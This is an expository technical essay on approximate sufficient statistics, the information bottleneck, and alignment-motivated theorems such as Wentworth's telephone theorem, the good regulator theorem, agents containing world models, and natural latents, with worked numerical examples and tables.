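Deficiencies add up when one summarises a summary, so approximate comparison with a fixed tolerance is not transitive, as *Complementary Information Sources* points out. The guarantee also covers only decisions about θ. *Approximate Computation via Le Cam Simulability* (2025) warns that a summary with a small error on one task can still lose information that another task requires. For example, a head count of one does not show which of the two coins landed heads.

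### The smallest exact summary

The complete data set is always a sufficient statistic, but it doesn't summarize anything. Statisticians therefore look for a minimal sufficient statistic, which is a function of every other sufficient statistic. *Information Bottleneck and its Applications in Deep Learning* (2019) describes it as the sufficient statistic that partitions the data most coarsely. For two distributions that give every data set positive probability, the minimal sufficient statistic is the likelihood ratio P(x)/Q(x). The factor h from the factorization theorem cancels in this ratio, so any sufficient statistic determines the ratio, and the ratio is itself sufficient.

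A coin that lands heads with probability 2/3 under P and 1/3 under Q is tossed 20 times. Each head doubles the likelihood ratio of P to Q and each tail halves it, so k heads give 2k − 20 bits of evidence for P. The minimal sufficient statistic is the number of heads, which has 21 possible values.

If the bias of each toss now shifts by a continuously distributed random amount of at most 0.001, separately under P and under Q, a head on the third toss may be worth 1.002 bits and a head on the eighth 0.999. Two sequences have the same likelihood ratio only if their evidence adds up to exactly the same total. For each pair of sequences, the shifts would have to satisfy an exact equation, which happens with probability zero. There are finitely many pairs, so with probability one no two sequences have the same likelihood ratio. The minimal sufficient statistic then separates all 2²⁰ sequences,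 so no exact summary is smaller than the full record.

| | Identical tosses | Slightly shifted tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Values of the minimal sufficient statistic | 21 | 1,048,576 |
| Its entropy under P | 3.1 bits | 18.4 bits |
| Evidence in the full data, D(P‖Q) | 6.7 bits | about 6.7 bits |
| Evidence lost by keeping only the head count | 0 | at most about 0.0003 bit |

The last row follows from the identity. Given the number of heads, a common bias has no effect on which tosses came up heads, so only differences between the shifts matter. The KL error grows with the square of these differences and is at most about 260 times the square of the largest shift. When the largest shift is a thousandth, Pinsker's inequality implies that data rebuilt from the head count give every event a probability within about one percentage point of its true value. If the largest shift is a millionth, the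 KL error is smaller by a factor of a million, but the minimal sufficient statistic still has 1,048,576 values.

A statistic that keeps nearly all the information still does so after a small change to the distributions, but a minimal sufficient statistic, the smallest exact summary, can lose that status. Minimality depends on which likelihood ratios are exactly equal, and an arbitrarily small change can make equal ratios differ. A small enough change cannot make different ratios equal, so the minimal sufficient statistic can suddenly become finer but not coarser. The common part of two variables is unstable in the opposite direction, since noise makes it coarser.

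The dimension of a sufficient statistic grows with the sample size unless the data come from an exponential family. This result is the Pitman–Koopman–Darmois theorem, cited in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020). Exponential families include repeated tosses of one coin and normal measurements with an unknown mean. A slight departure from the normal shape can put a model outside this class. The average of 1,000 measurements may then still contain nearly all the information about the mean, although no short summary is exactly sufficient.

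### Summaries with a tolerance

Allowing an error can make a summary much smaller, even when a compact exact one exists. Hayashi and Tan (2016), in *Minimum Rates of Approximate Sufficient Statistics*, ask how much memory is needed to store a summary of n independent observations from which their distribution can be rebuilt. For a model with d free parameters, such as a die with d + 1 faces, storing the exact counts takes about d·log₂ n bits. If a small error is allowed, (d/2)·log₂ n bits plus a constant are enough. For a million tosses of one coin, the leading term falls from about 20 bits to about 10.

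The saving is possible because the head count fluctuates by about √n from one series of tosses to the next, so its last digits are mostly noise. Hayashi and Tan round the fraction of heads to a grid whose spacing is a small multiple of 1/√n. To rebuild the data, they randomly pick a head count that rounds to the stored value, then a random sequence with that many heads. For long series, a fine enough grid makes the KL error as small as desired, and refining the grid adds only to the constant.

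The factor of one half is provably the best possible. No method can lower the coefficient of log₂ n below d/2, even if the total variation distance is allowed to be close to its maximum of 1. Under smoothness conditions, the same rate with vanishing total variation error also applies outside exponential families, where the exact summary may have to grow with the data.

The information bottleneck replaces the minimal sufficient statistic in a similar way, but for any pair of variables. It summarises the data X with a possibly noisy variable U, chosen to be informative about a quantity Y. In one version, defined in *Separable Computation of Information Measures* (2025), U maximises I(U;Y) subject to I(U;X) ≤ R, where R is a limit in bits. The same paper places the method within rate-distortion theory, the study of how few bits a description needs when it may contain errors. Here the error is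 the KL divergence between the distribution of Y given the data and its distribution given the summary. The average error is I(X;Y) − I(U;Y), the information about Y that the summary loses.

Another version minimises I(U;X) while requiring I(U;Y) to reach some threshold. *Likelihood Ratio Exponential Families* (2020) notes that the minimal sufficient statistic is the solution when the threshold is the full I(X;Y), and that lower thresholds generalise it. The instability therefore returns at the full threshold. In the example of the 20 shifted tosses, let Y be the true hypothesis, with P and Q equally likely. The data contain 0.78 bit about Y, and a summary that keeps all of it needs 19.1 bits. If the summary may lose 0.0002 bit, the head count is enough and needs only 3.9 bits.

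In the bottleneck problem with any finite alphabet and a fixed budget R above zero, a small change in the distribution changes the best achievable I(U;Y) only slightly. The change may push the best summary slightly over the budget, but randomly erasing the summary in a small fraction of cases brings it back under.

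## Early alignment theorems on summaries and internal models

An AI system that learns from data makes its own summaries, and people who want to understand or steer the system want to know what those summaries will contain. Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that most systems that learn about the world end up with similar summaries, because noise destroys most other information over long distances. In *Natural Abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) separate this hypothesis from the mathematics behind it and formally prove two of Wentworth's theorems. In an older line of work, which began in cybernetics, researchers have tried to prove that anything that controls its surroundings well must contain a model of them. Most of these theorems assume perfect summaries, perfect control or infinite distance, but their users need versions for finite, noisy systems.

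### Messages passed down a line

In the game of telephone, players whisper a message down a line. Let M₀ be the original message and M₁, M₂, … the later versions, each of which depends only on the one before. Wentworth (2021) argues in *The Telephone Theorem* that information is lost in the long run unless the players pass it on almost perfectly. He argues that the surviving information must be carried by deterministic constraints, quantities with exactly the same value in neighbouring messages. In a box of gas, for example, the number of molecules and the total energy stay useful for long-term predictions, while collisions soon scramble the individual positions.

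In the formal version by Chan, Lang and Jenner, the variables are discrete or have densities. Then there are functions fₙ such that fₙ(Mₙ) keeps all the information Mₙ has about M₀ and converges in probability to a limit. One can always take fₙ(Mₙ) to be the posterior, the distribution of M₀ given Mₙ.

The proof follows the mutual information I(M₀;Mₙ), which can never rise along the chain or fall below zero, and so converges if it starts out finite. By the chain rule, the loss at one step is

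I(M₀;Mₙ) − I(M₀;Mₙ₊₁) = I(M₀;Mₙ|Mₙ₊₁).

If the loss is exactly zero, M₀ is independent of Mₙ given Mₙ₊₁. It is also independent of Mₙ₊₁ given Mₙ, because the messages form a chain. These are the premises of the double Markov theorem, so M₀ depends on the two messages only through their common part. The posterior over M₀ is then the same given either message, so it is exactly conserved.

However, convergence implies only that the losses tend to zero, so any of them may still be positive. The double Markov theorem has no approximate version that keeps the exact common part, so the argument does not establish exact conservation at any finite step. It does bound how much the posterior changes. The loss at a step equals the average KL divergence between the posteriors before and after it, so by Pinsker's inequality, a loss of δ bits moves the posterior by at most √(0.347δ) on average, in total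 variation distance. The same bound holds for the total loss between any two players, however many others are between them.

The convergence itself also follows from Lévy's downward theorem, a standard result about martingales. Since later messages add no information about the original message once Mₙ is known, the posterior given Mₙ equals the posterior given Mₙ and all later messages. Each step along the chain removes one message from this conditioning set, so by the theorem the posterior probability of each possible original message converges with probability 1.

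### Two chains that leak

The original message is the result of a fair coin toss, and each player may reverse the message when passing it on. In the first chain, every player reverses it with probability 0.001. In the second, later players are more careful, and the n-th player reverses it with probability 1/(2(n + 1)²), which is 1/8 for the first player, 1/18 for the second and 1/32 for the third. The table shows how many bits of information about the toss remain.

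| Players | Constant error rate | Shrinking error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.989 | 0.456 |
| 10 | 0.920 | 0.227 |
| 100 | 0.561 | 0.193 |
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.189 |
| 10,000 | 0.000 | 0.189 |

Neither chain has an exactly conserved quantity at any step, because a reversal is always possible. The second chain still retains 0.189 bit of information about the original toss indefinitely. Its error probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 the message eventually stops changing, and its final value matches the original toss with probability 3/4.

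Someone who hears a 1 from the first player assigns a probability of 87.5% to the toss having been a 1. This figure falls at every later step and approaches 75%, so successive posteriors are never equal. Chan and his co-authors warn in an appendix, *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions*, that the probability of fₙ(Mₙ) equalling fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁) can be zero for every n, although the difference between them vanishes in the limit.

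Wentworth had described such a case himself, under the heading "The Big Loophole". Someone cuts two pieces of string to match an original, then two to match each of those, and so on, throwing away the older pieces each time. If each cut has an independent error of about a millimetre, individual strings drift further from the original length with each generation. But the typical error of a generation's average length never exceeds a millimetre, because the new errors increasingly cancel. The average therefore carries information about the original through any number of generations, even though it is never exactly the same from one generation to the next.

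The theorem is correct but of little use for the chain with a constant error rate. All the information disappears in the limit, but more than half a bit remains after 100 players, almost three times as much as in the other chain. Chan, Lang and Jenner argue that most interesting abstractions exist only at such intermediate distances. For example, the speed of a rotating gear matters to someone a few feet away, but noise removes every trace of it before it could matter in another galaxy.

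A small loss at one step does not show that information will last, either. If a one-bit message passes through 1,000 players, at least one of them must lose no more than 0.001 bit, because there is only one bit to lose. At that step the posterior moves by less than 0.02 on average, but 1,000 losses of 0.001 bit are enough to erase the whole message.

The theorem also does not determine how large the surviving summary is. If every player repeats a long message perfectly, the summary is as long as the message. Wentworth had cited the theorem as support for low-dimensional summaries, but Chan and his co-authors objected that it does not address dimension. Wentworth agreed that his claim was too strong.

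### A short summary of a lot of data

Wentworth's second theorem takes a low-dimensional summary as its premise. Wentworth (2021), in *Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois*, extends the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem on exponential families from observations with a single distribution to observations with different distributions, such as the results of many different experiments that depend on the same physical constants θ. If the observations are independent given θ and have a sufficient statistic of D numbers, then

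P(x|θ) = (1/Z(θ)) · exp(u(θ) · Σ gᵢ(xᵢ)) · ∏ hᵢ(xᵢ) · ∏ P(xⱼ|θ),

where u and the gᵢ have at most D components and Z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The sum and the first product run over the ordinary observations. The last product runs over the exceptions, which can have any distribution but number at most D. For a thousand observations and a summary of five numbers, at least 995 observations must therefore have the exponential form.

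The proof compares each θ with a fixed reference value θ₀. The evidence for θ is the sum of ln[P(xᵢ|θ)/P(xᵢ|θ₀)] over the observations. A sufficient statistic determines this sum for every θ, so the list of sums can vary in at most D independent directions as the data change. Some set of at most D observations can move the list in as many independent directions as possible through small changes. With that set held fixed, a change in any other observation must move the list within the same directions, because a new direction would exceed the maximum. The evidence from each of the other observations is therefore a combination of at most D fixed functions of θ, which is the exponential form. Observations in the chosen set may be exceptions.

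This argument requires smooth functions, because otherwise one could pack all the data into the digits of a single number, and the theorem would be false. The range of possible observations also must not depend on θ. A reader of Wentworth's post pointed out that the maximum of a sample is sufficient for a uniform distribution between 0 and θ, even though these distributions are not an exponential family.

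Another version allows the observations to depend on each other, provided they form a Bayesian network with few arrows. Each exception can then make its neighbours and their children exceptions too. In a circuit whose gates each have two inputs and two outputs, there are fewer than 36D exceptions in total. If there are more than D observations and they are independent and identically distributed, symmetry rules out any exceptions.

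Wentworth expected small violations of the assumptions to produce only small violations of the conclusion, because the methods in the proof are "smooth", but he gave no bound. The proof does not supply one because it requires all the directions beyond the first D to be exactly absent, while a summary that loses little information on average can leave many directions with small effects.

The Cauchy distribution shows how little a nearly sufficient summary forces. It has a bell shape with very heavy tails, and its density is proportional to 1/(1 + (x − θ)²), where θ is the centre. For large samples, the maximum likelihood estimate of θ is a single number that loses only about as much information as 2.5 observations contain, whether the sample has a thousand observations or a million. With a one-number summary, the approximate theorem would require nearly every observation to have a nearly exponential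 form with one function g. The evidence for θ = 10 over θ = 0 would then be nearly a straight-line function of the evidence for θ = −10 over θ = 0. It is far from one:

| Observation | Evidence for θ = 10, in bits | Evidence for θ = −10, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −2.0 | 6.7 |
| 0 | −6.7 | −6.7 |
| 10 | 6.7 | −2.0 |

An approximate exponential form does hold locally, among values of θ so close together that the sample barely distinguishes them. But this is true of smooth families in general, so it does not depend on having a summary.

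The gap between exact and approximate summaries also bears on a puzzle of the statistician Persi Diaconis, which Cook (2020) describes in *Sufficient statistic paradox*. Useful exact summaries require exponential families, yet modern statistics uses far richer classes of distributions. The conflict is much smaller if nearly sufficient summaries are good enough.

Nate Soares, who had worked on similar ideas at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised a different objection. He argued that the theorem assumes the most important point, that a small summary exists, and does not explain when one does. Wentworth accepted that this was a big gap. He had hoped to close it by showing that information which survives at a distance always leads to an exponential form. According to Chan, Lang and Jenner, he later found that his proof was wrong and put the chance that the statement itself is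 false at 80%.

### Must a good regulator contain a model?

A regulator responds to disturbances to keep an outcome steady. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, claimed that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic with the system it regulates. In their setting, the state S of the system and the regulator's action R together determine an outcome Z, and success means a low entropy H(Z). They proved that the simplest optimal regulator always responds to a given state with the same action, so R is a function of S.

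To see why, suppose that the regulator sometimes responds to the same state with actions that have different outcomes. Shifting probability from the less common of these outcomes to the more common one lowers H(Z), so the regulator was not optimal. If several actions have the same outcome, a regulator can choose among them at random without raising H(Z), and only the simplicity requirement rules this out.

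For some systems, this result has a good approximate version. Suppose S is a random digit, the regulator chooses a digit R, and the outcome Z is the last digit of S + R. The regulator can hold Z constant by cancelling S. Once S is known, R and Z determine each other, so H(R|S) = H(Z|S) ≤ H(Z). If the regulator keeps H(Z) below 0.01 bit, then H(R|S) is also below 0.01 bit, so its action is nearly a function of S.

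Such a function may not deserve to be called a model. If the same action is best in every state, the optimal regulator ignores the system, but its constant output still counts as a function of S. *Thoughts on the Good Regulator Theorem* concludes that the main theorem is correct but trivial. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, objects to the title and summary of the original paper because people who make a model usually try to reconstruct the system's variables.

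His repair gives the regulator a memory. The regulator receives some data X about the system and stores a summary M. It receives its task only after storing M, and must choose an action using only M and the task. Suppose that for any two different posteriors of S there is a possible task in which no single action is best for both. An optimal regulator must then store different summaries for different posteriors. If it also stores as little information as possible, M is equivalent to the posterior distribution of S given X.

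The exact theorem treats posteriors that differ in the tenth decimal place the same as posteriors that differ greatly. Suppose S is 0 or 1, and a regulator must decide whether to buy a ticket that pays 1 if S = 1, at a random price between 0 and 1. The best rule is to buy whenever the posterior probability p of S = 1 exceeds the price. Some possible prices lie between any two values of p, so an optimal regulator must distinguish all values. If p is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the regulator needs infinitely many memory states.

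A regulator with ten memory states can record which tenth of the interval contains p and act on the midpoint. Its expected profit is 0.1663, only 0.25% below the optimal regulator's 0.1667. This regulator merges infinitely many posteriors, just as rounding a sufficient statistic merges many likelihood ratios.

For this task the loss equals half the average squared distance between p and the mean of the values stored together with it. A regulator with expected loss r therefore determines p with a root-mean-square error of √(2r), which is 0.03 for the regulator with ten states. This is an approximate version of the theorem with a square-root rate, but it holds only on average. If some evidence turns up once in 10,000 cases, misjudging p completely in those cases adds at most 0.00005 to the expected loss. The result also depends on the distribution of prices. If prices between 0.4 and 0.6 never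 occur, even an optimal regulator can merge every posterior in that range.

If the regulator must report a probability distribution for S, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true state, its loss in bits is exactly I(S;X) − I(S;M). The regulator then faces the information bottleneck problem, and if the loss is small, the posterior based on its memory is close on average to the true posterior given X.

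Later work has weakened the other assumptions. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* allows the outcome to depend on chance as well as on S and R. In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) note that many simple artificial creatures perform tasks with no apparent model. They prove that whenever an agent succeeds at a regulation task, an observer can interpret it as having and updating beliefs about its environment. The model is then part of a consistent interpretation of the agent and need not correspond to a separate part inside it.

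### World models recovered from behaviour

Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent which keeps making good decisions when parts of its environment change must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. For nearly all environments in their setting, the model's error grows in proportion to the agent's regret (its shortfall from the best possible performance) when the regret is small. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related theorem for agents that pursue many goals in one fixed environment.

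The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can see which state it is in. Every state is reachable from every other, and the agent has at least two actions. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P. The agent receives a goal, which may be a sequence of up to n steps to complete in order, or a choice between such sequences. Its failure rate is at most δ if, for every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. For any n above 1, the agent's behaviour then determines an estimate P̂ of each transition probability with

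|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

The proof extracts this estimate from the agent's choices between two goals. The agent will try the action m times and must commit in advance to reaching s′ either at most k times or more than k times. A perfect agent picks the more likely goal. As k rises, its choice switches near k = mP, so the switching point gives P to within about 1/m.

An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, but it can pick the less likely goal only if that goal has probability at least (1 − δ)/2, since otherwise its failure rate would exceed δ. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that the number of successes differs from mP by at least t is at most mP(1 − P)/t². The switching point is therefore within √[2mP(1 − P)/(1 − δ)] of mP, apart from rounding. Dividing by m gives the theorem's bound, with m in place of n − 1.

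For a transition with probability one half, the bound on the error is as follows.

| Goal length n | δ = 0 | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 0.071 | 0.075 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 10,001 | 0.0071 | 0.0075 | 0.010 | 0.022 |

The goal length n matters much more than the failure rate δ. Even an agent that achieves a tenth of the best possible success rate must encode an accurate model if its guarantee extends to long enough goals. For small δ and large n, Richens and colleagues give a sharper bound on the model's error, with one term of order δ/√n and another of order 1/n.

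The guarantee is weak for rare events. If P is 0.001, the guarantee for goals of 101 steps with a failure rate of 0.1 allows an error of 0.0047, nearly five times P, so the model may leave the event out. Guaranteeing an error of at most a tenth of P would require goals of about 222,000 steps. Errors also add up when one uses the model to simulate the future. If each action has two possible results, an error of 0.0075 per step can grow to 0.1 in 14 steps, even though the agent can pursue goals of 10,001 steps.

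An agent that cares only about the next state need not encode any transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues prove that even when such an agent acts optimally, its behaviour gives only trivial bounds on those probabilities. The agent has to know which action is more likely to work, but it behaves the same way whether the chances of success are 90% and 80% or 20% and 10%.

Unlike the other theorems in this section, this one gives an explicit error bound for imperfect agents. It makes the demanding assumption that the failure rate holds for every goal in the class, although the proof uses only about n goals for each estimate. In experiments, Richens and colleagues recovered accurate models even from agents that strongly violated this assumption. The model's average error fell roughly as one over the square root of the longest goal length at which the agent's average regret stayed within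 0.04.

The word "contain" in the title, like "model" in the good regulator theorem, needs careful reading. An outside algorithm can calculate the transition probabilities from how the agent behaves when given many different goals. This doesn't imply that the agent stores the probabilities in one place or consults them when it plans.

### From infinite systems to finite ones

One of the main criticisms of Wentworth's theorems was that they lacked finite versions. By 2022 he had partly replaced information at a distance with redundancy, the idea that a good abstraction appears in many places at once. *What is it that makes the concept of “pencil” a good abstraction?* illustrates this with a gear. One can read the gear's overall rotation from any part of it, and once the rotation is known, distant parts rattle independently. Formally, information is redundant if it never changes when one repeatedly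 picks a variable and redraws it from its distribution given all the others.

Soares objected that the resulting theorem applies only to infinitely many variables, while there are only finitely many windows or trees in the world. He also found an example in which the information in the infinite system is not the limit of the information in the finite ones.

Noisy copies of a coin toss show how this can happen. Suppose 100 variables each copy one fair toss, and each copy is wrong with probability 0.01. Every pattern of zeros and ones is possible, so resampling the variables one at a time eventually removes all dependence on the starting pattern, and the redundant information is zero bits. The same is true of a million copies. With infinitely many copies, though, resampling them one at a time never changes the share of ones, so the toss can always be recovered and the redundant information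 is one bit.

Limiting the number of resamplings removes the discontinuity. The majority among the 100 copies can change only if the process passes through a pattern with exactly 50 ones. Such patterns have a total probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁷², so the chance that the majority changes within 10⁷⁰ resamplings is below 7%. The toss is therefore redundant in practice, although it has no redundancy under the definition with unlimited resampling.

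Wentworth agreed with Soares and with Chan and his co-authors that the theory needed finite approximations. He said he had kept his proofs informal partly because he did not yet know how best to handle them, and later said he had underestimated the difficulty. *The Lightcone Theorem* (Wentworth, 2023) proposed a different foundation that is exact for finite networks. The construction starts from one sample of all the variables and resamples them for T rounds. In each round a variable can influence only its neighbours, so variables more than 2T links apart are exactly independent given the starting sample. However, the starting sample is as large as the system itself, so the theorem leaves open how small a summary could replace it.

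Another repair, which needs no chain, comes from an unpublished version of the telephone theorem that Wentworth described to Chan and his co-authors, who sketch it in their appendix. Suppose many variables together give information about a target Y, and we remove them one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal loses the most information about Y. The losses cannot add up to more than H(Y), so with 1,000 variables and H(Y) = 10 bits, some removal loses at most 0.01 bit. Removing any other variable at that stage would lose no more, so each variable still present is redundant to within 0.01 bit given the others.

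This result holds for any finite number of variables, but it doesn't guarantee an interesting abstraction. The remaining variables may carry no information about Y. And if each variable appears twice, removing any one loses nothing, so even information that exists in only two places counts as redundant. Chan and his co-authors therefore suggest testing what information remains when several variables are removed at once.

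Natural latents replace the limits with conditions on a finite set of variables, and each condition has its own error in bits. Wentworth and Lorell presented the handling of approximation as a particular advantage of the mathematics, calling it "a major piece missing previously".

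## Natural latents and translation between two agents

Two people can make the same predictions while thinking in different terms. A harbour master who forecasts high water from the positions of the sun and moon may agree to the minute with one who uses a long table of past tides. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine saw this as a general problem, since theories with exactly the same testable predictions can have completely different internal structures. In practice, though, small children learn new words from a handful of examples, and separately trained neural networks often arrive at similar internal representations. Wentworth and Lorell therefore ask when an agent can guarantee that its own concepts are functions of another agent's, without knowing what the other agent's concepts are.

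### Latents with errors

Suppose Alice and Bob both predict two observations, X₁ and X₂, and agree on their joint distribution. Alice explains the observations with a latent G, and Bob with a latent L. Bob's latent accounts for nearly all the dependence between the observations, so I(X₁;X₂|L) is small. Alice wants to be sure that G is nearly a function of L, meaning H(G|L) is small.

She can be sure of this if G is a natural latent. Such a latent has three errors:

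- the mediation error I(X₁;X₂|G), the number of bits that X₁ and X₂ still share once G is known,
- the redundancy errors H(G|X₁) and H(G|X₂), the uncertainty about G that remains for someone who sees only one of the observations.

G is natural to within ε if all three errors are at most ε. These are the errors for a deterministic latent. The comparison with Wyner's common information used the weaker redundancy errors I(G;X₁|X₂) and I(G;X₂|X₁), which ignore any random noise in G that doesn't come from X₁ or X₂. Bob's latent cannot determine that noise, so bounding H(G|L) requires the stricter deterministic errors.

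Suppose a grower plants a field with either tulips or sunflowers, and two people each pick one flower. The species is a natural latent over the two flowers. Either flower alone shows which species the field contains, and once the species is known, the details of one flower give hardly any information about the other. The errors are small but not zero. A flower may have lost its petals, which adds to a redundancy error, and a dry summer may have stunted the whole field, which adds to the mediation error. *A visual guide to natural latents* also uses tulips and sunflowers, since even people who know little botany would sort them into two kinds.

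### The bound and its proof

For any four variables X₁, X₂, L and G,

H(G|L) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|L) + H(G|X₁) + H(G|X₂).

Intuitively, L must contain G because X₁ and X₂ each reveal G, and L accounts for everything they share. The proof takes four steps.

1. Learning X₁ removes part of the uncertainty about G that L leaves, so H(G|L) = I(G;X₁|L) + H(G|X₁,L).
2. Extra knowledge cannot increase uncertainty on average, so H(G|X₁,L) ≤ H(G|X₁).
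3. By decomposition and the chain rule, I(G;X₁|L) ≤ I(G,X₂;X₁|L) = I(X₁;X₂|L) + I(G;X₁|X₂,L).
4. X₁ cannot give more information about G than there is uncertainty about it, so I(G;X₁|X₂,L) ≤ H(G|X₂,L) ≤ H(G|X₂).

Combining these gives the bound. Every step holds for all distributions, so the exact theorem has a linear approximate version with constant 1. Wentworth and Lorell derive their version using rules for Bayesian networks, under which errors add in the same way.

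None of the coefficients can be lower. If X₁, X₂ and G are copies of one coin toss and L is constant, both sides equal 1 bit, and the only nonzero error term is the mediation error. Both sides also equal 1 bit if X₂ and G are copies of one coin toss and X₁ and L are constant, but then the only nonzero error term is H(G|X₁).

Now suppose Bob is a seed merchant who describes the field by batch numbers from his catalogue. Given the batch number, the two flowers still share 0.02 bit of information, and each flower leaves 0.01 bit of uncertainty about the species. The species then has at most 0.02 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.04 bit of uncertainty given the batch number. For a variable with two values, the probability that the best guess is wrong is at most half the remaining entropy in bits. Someone who knows only the batch number can therefore name the species correctly at least 98% of the time.

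The three terms on the right depend only on how L and G each relate to the observations. The bound therefore holds however L and G relate to each other, and Alice needs to know only the mediation error of Bob's latent. The bound also covers more than two observations, because a latent that mediates between all of them mediates between any two with no larger error. Alice can therefore choose the two that determine G best.

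Wentworth and Lorell work an example with a coin whose bias, L, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Carol tosses it in two batches of 1,000, X₁ and X₂, and G is the median of the first batch, which is the more common result. The tosses are independent given the bias, so the mediation error is zero. The first batch determines G, and the second leaves 0.058 bit of uncertainty about it, nearly all from coins that are close to fair. The bound on the uncertainty about G given the bias is therefore 0.058 bit, and the actual uncertainty is about 0.041 bit. Wentworth and Lorell count the larger redundancy error twice and get a bound of 0.12 bit.

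Neither variable in this example is a good natural latent. The two batches share about 3.9 bits, and the median can account for at most 1 of those bits, so its mediation error is at least 2.8 bits. The bias mediates perfectly but is not redundant enough. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) works out how far it falls short for two long runs of rolls of a biased die. As with the two thermometers, the second run adds about half a bit of information about the bias, however long the runs are. The stricter redundancy error is infinite, because no finite run determines all the digits of a real number. Making it finite requires rounding the bias, which lowers the redundancy errors but raises the mediation error.

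### Why only natural latents will do

Wentworth and Lorell also prove a converse. Suppose Alice's latent G mediates, and she wants H(G|L) to be at most δ for every L that Bob could use to explain the observations. Bob could use L = X₁ or L = X₂. Each is a perfect mediator, because a variable has no remaining uncertainty once it is known. Alice's guarantee therefore requires both H(G|X₁) ≤ δ and H(G|X₂) ≤ δ, so G must be a natural latent. In the other direction, redundancy errors of at most ε guarantee H(G|L) ≤ 2ε for every perfect mediator L. The bounds in the approximate theorem and its converse thus differ only by a factor of 2.

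Applying the bound to other pairs of latents gives two more results. A natural latent is nearly a function of every mediator, so no mediator can contain much less information than it does. Any variable that each observation nearly determines is nearly a function of the natural latent, so the two observations reveal almost nothing in common beyond it. If Alice and Bob both use natural latents, each latent nearly determines the other.

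Many pairs of observations have no natural latent with small errors, so the choice of observations matters. A single roll of a die reveals little about its bias, so Wentworth and Lorell suggest treating the first 500 rolls as one observation and the next 500 as the other. For a process with many steps, they expect the natural latent between the first and last states to be the part of the state that the process almost certainly conserves, provided the steps thoroughly scramble everything else. This claim resembles the telephone theorem but does not require an infinite chain.

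Wentworth and Lorell hope that scientists can use the theorem to choose concepts that will outlast their theories. A concept that is a natural latent over two parts of the world carries over to any later theory that makes the same predictions about those parts and explains their connection. A small H(G|L) means that some function computes G from L, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone can find that function. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that people who talk to each other must still work out which words refer to which latents. Both agents must also divide the world into the same X₁ and X₂. If Bob's latent misses part of the connection between them, the full amount it misses is added to the bound.

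### Two agents who disagree about a channel

The bound compares G and L under a single distribution of the observations. Real agents learn from different data, so their predictions differ somewhat. In June 2024, *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* gave a counterexample to a version of the claim that two agents' natural latents contain nearly the same information whenever the divergence between their distributions is small.

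X₁ is the input to a communication channel, a uniformly random string of a million bits, and X₂ is the output. The output equals the input if the channel works, and is another random string, independent of the input, if the channel is broken. Alice assigns a probability of only 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in 10¹⁵, to the channel being broken. Bob assigns the same probability to it working. Alice can use the input as her latent, and Bob needs none, so his can be a constant.

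| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the channel works | 1 − 2⁻⁵⁰ | 2⁻⁵⁰ |
| Latent | the input | a constant |
| Mediation error, in bits | 0 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Larger redundancy error, in bits | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0 |
| Information about the observations, in bits | 1,000,000 | 0 |

Both errors are tiny because each is a million bits multiplied by a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰. One arises when the channel turns out to be broken, so that the output leaves Alice's entire latent undetermined, and the other when the channel turns out to work, so that Bob's constant doesn't account for the million matching bits.

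The divergences are about 50 bits in either direction. When the output equals the input, Alice's probability for what happened is about 2⁵⁰ times Bob's, and when it doesn't, Bob's is about 2⁵⁰ times Alice's. In general, with strings of N bits and mixing weights of 2⁻ᴹ, the divergences are about M bits and the latents' errors are about N/2ᴹ. The errors are small when M is somewhat larger than log₂ N, so the difference between the latents can be exponentially larger than the divergences.

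A divergence of fifty bits is large, even though it is small compared with a million. The two distributions barely overlap. Their total variation distance is within 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of its maximum of 1, and a single transmission would almost certainly show which agent is wrong. The post also describes the distributions as intuitively very different. The example rules out any bound that grows more slowly than exponentially with the divergence, but does not show what happens when the divergence is close to zero.

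### Divergences far below one bit

If Bob's latent is exactly natural, a small divergence does little harm. Let P be Alice's distribution and Q Bob's, with D(P||Q) = δ, and attach L to both by the same conditional distribution given the observations. This leaves the divergence unchanged, so by the factorization transfer rule, L mediates under P to within δ. The observations that determine L with certainty under Q also do so under P, because a finite divergence means that whatever is impossible under Q is impossible under P. The bound then gives

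H(G|L) ≤ δ + H(G|X₁) + H(G|X₂),

and H(L|G) is at most the mediation error of G. The translation theorem therefore survives a small disagreement in this case, again with constant 1.

This protection disappears once Bob's latent has errors of its own, even tiny ones. Suppose instead that both agents think the channel is almost certainly broken. Bob gives it a probability of 10⁻¹⁵ of working, and Alice gives it 0.0002. Then D(P||Q) is 0.007 bit, D(Q||P) is 0.0003 bit and the total variation distance is 0.0002. A constant is still natural for Bob to within 10⁻⁹ bit. For Alice, it leaves about 200 bits unexplained, because under her model a million bits match once in 5,000 transmissions.

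Alice therefore needs a better latent. Let G be the transmitted string if the output equals the input, and the word "broken" otherwise. Its mediation error is practically zero. Its redundancy errors are 0.003 bit each, because someone who sees only one end of the channel cannot be sure whether it worked. G has an entropy of about 200 bits under P, and Bob's constant contains none of that information.

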